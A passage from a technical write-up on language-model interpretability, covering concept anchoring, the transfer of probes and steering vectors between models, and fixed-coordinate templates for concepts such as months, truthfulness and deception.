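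Chen reports that nearly all the anchors in the coordinates are active at once, with an effective number of about 160 out of 161, so the overall level of activity doesn't pick out the few concepts involved in a step. The variance also didn't reliably indicate whether the generated code was correct. An earlier analysis had seemed to predict errors well, but this result disappeared when Chen compared tokens at matching positions. At the point where a failing program departed from the correct solution, the variance scored 0.49 at distinguishing failing from passing runs, where 0.5 is chance.

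The sequence of similarities didn't reliably identify the prompt either. Chen stored the sequences from 402 programming tasks and ran 94 of the tasks again with some randomness. The new sequence was closest to the stored one for the same task in only about 8 per cent of cases. An exact replay of the stored text matched 99 per cent of the time.

These results show a weakness in using anchors to restore names. The name identifies the text that produced the anchor, but high similarity to that anchor doesn't establish that the model is using the concept.

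### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

If researchers can transfer the names of directions from one model to another, they don't have to find every direction again. They run the same neutral texts through both models, fit a map M from the first model's activations to the second's, and use M to carry over a probe or steering vector.

The choice of equivalence class determines how to map a vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, multiply steering vectors by the map M. For probes, they fit a second map in the reverse direction and use its transpose. If M were a rotation, both procedures would give the same vector.

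They tested truthfulness and sentiment on every ordered pair of three models from different families, making 12 cases. Probes transferred from the first model to the second kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the second model's own, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases.

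The gap partly reflects the scale, which compresses differences near the top, where the original probes scored. On a scale without this ceiling, probes kept 65 to 79 per cent and led in nine cases. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers set in advance. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the maps rather than from a real difference between the models.

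Even within one model, the best probe may differ from the best steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions of the form

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance within each group. A large λ gives nearly the same direction as Δμ, and a smaller one corrects for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. Probes worked best with a fairly small λ, and steering worked best closer to Δμ. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of Δμ at the same level of disturbance to unrelated text. For sentiment, it steered about as well as Δμ.

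A fixed-coordinate template that puts truthfulness on one axis therefore has to specify whether the axis is for reading or for steering. One axis could serve both purposes if training made variation along Δμ uncorrelated, within each group, with variation in all other directions, because the covariance correction would then leave the direction of Δμ unchanged.

Earlier work transferred steering vectors in other ways. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that change the language of a response and moved them from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one. The transfer worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between.

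Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, apply an affine map to the steering vector, including the map's constant shift. Including the shift is hard to justify, because a steering vector is a difference between two activations, and adding the same shift to both doesn't change their difference.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a linear map between the output-layer token vectors of two models and uses it to transfer steering vectors. When activations change by a linear map, token vectors change by its inverse transpose, so this procedure is correct only if the map is close to a rotation, possibly with rescaling. In most cases, the transferred vectors had effects similar to the originals, between Llama models and between GPT-2 models. This is consistent with a rotation, but comparing trends is a weaker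 test than measuring how much of the effect survives.

### Does alignment only postpone the search?

A critic could object that a template defined up to rotation leaves the hard part of interpretation undone. After training, researchers still have to collect labelled examples and find each concept's direction, as in any other network.

Knowing the shape that a group of related concepts forms greatly reduces how many numbers researchers must estimate to locate them. Finding the directions of twelve months separately in 4,096 dimensions means estimating 12 × 4,095 = 49,140 numbers. If the months form an even ring around a known centre, researchers need only 8,189, all of which they can estimate from labelled examples of January and April. They can then predict the positions of the other ten months and test those predictions. Training a separate probe for each month doesn't allow this test,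 because a probe for January can't be used to predict where March should be.

The objection is much stronger for a single concept. Any direction can be rotated into any other, so a template that contains only a direction for deception, defined up to rotation, specifies nothing. It becomes informative only when it includes the angles between deception and other concepts that researchers can identify, such as error or fiction.

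A template is more informative about a concept when that concept is closely related to the anchors. Suppose a template gives the cosines between deception and ten mutually perpendicular anchors. If each cosine is 0.3, the anchors determine a component of deception's unit vector with length √(10 × 0.3²), or about 0.95, and this component alone points within about 18 degrees of the right direction. If each cosine is 0.1, the component has a length of only 0.32 and the estimate is off by about 72 degrees, so most of the search for the direction remains.

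Even with fixed coordinates, researchers still have to check after training whether the model uses the chosen axis and whether it keeps the same information elsewhere, as Phi-3-Mini did for programming. Anchoring and alignment both depend on good labels. Anchoring needs them during training, whereas alignment can use labels collected later, including for concepts that nobody thought of beforehand.

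### Fixing some concepts and relating the rest

A template can combine the two approaches. The subspace term in Sparse Concept Anchoring confines a group of concepts to the subspace spanned by chosen axes, without fixing their positions within it. In one experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski confined vivid colours to the first two axes and anchored red to the first. The colours formed a wheel, and the anchor fixed its orientation except for a reflection, so yellow could lie on either side of red.

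A subspace constraint leaves little freedom. Confining a ring of months to two chosen axes out of 4,096 fixes 8,188 of the 8,189 arbitrary numbers, leaving free only the ring's angle within the plane and the direction in which the months run. Researchers benefit by knowing which two axes to examine. If the network can't easily rotate the ring into that plane, leaving the angle free won't help much.

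Another option is to fix a few concepts and specify only the angles of the others. If the fixed concepts span r dimensions, the rest of the arrangement can still rotate in the remaining d − r. Ordinary concepts such as months don't need fixed axes. It makes sense to reserve those for concepts that people need to monitor constantly or may want to remove, because ablating a concept cleanly requires an axis with nothing else on it.

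The fixed directions have to agree with the target relations. Putting deception and fiction on separate axes makes their cosine zero, which would conflict with a relational target of 0.3. Researchers could instead measure the angles between the concepts in an existing model and choose fixed directions with the same angles. But concepts that aren't orthogonal can't each have their own axis, so ablating one would also affect the other. Researchers would have to choose between keeping the measured angle and making one of the concepts easy to remove.

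Adding more fixed concepts could also make training harder. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that the pulls and repulsions may compete as their number grows. They suggest that anchoring multi-dimensional concepts to subspaces may help by reducing the number of competing terms. They tested an anchor combined with a subspace only on colours, in a network with a few dimensions.
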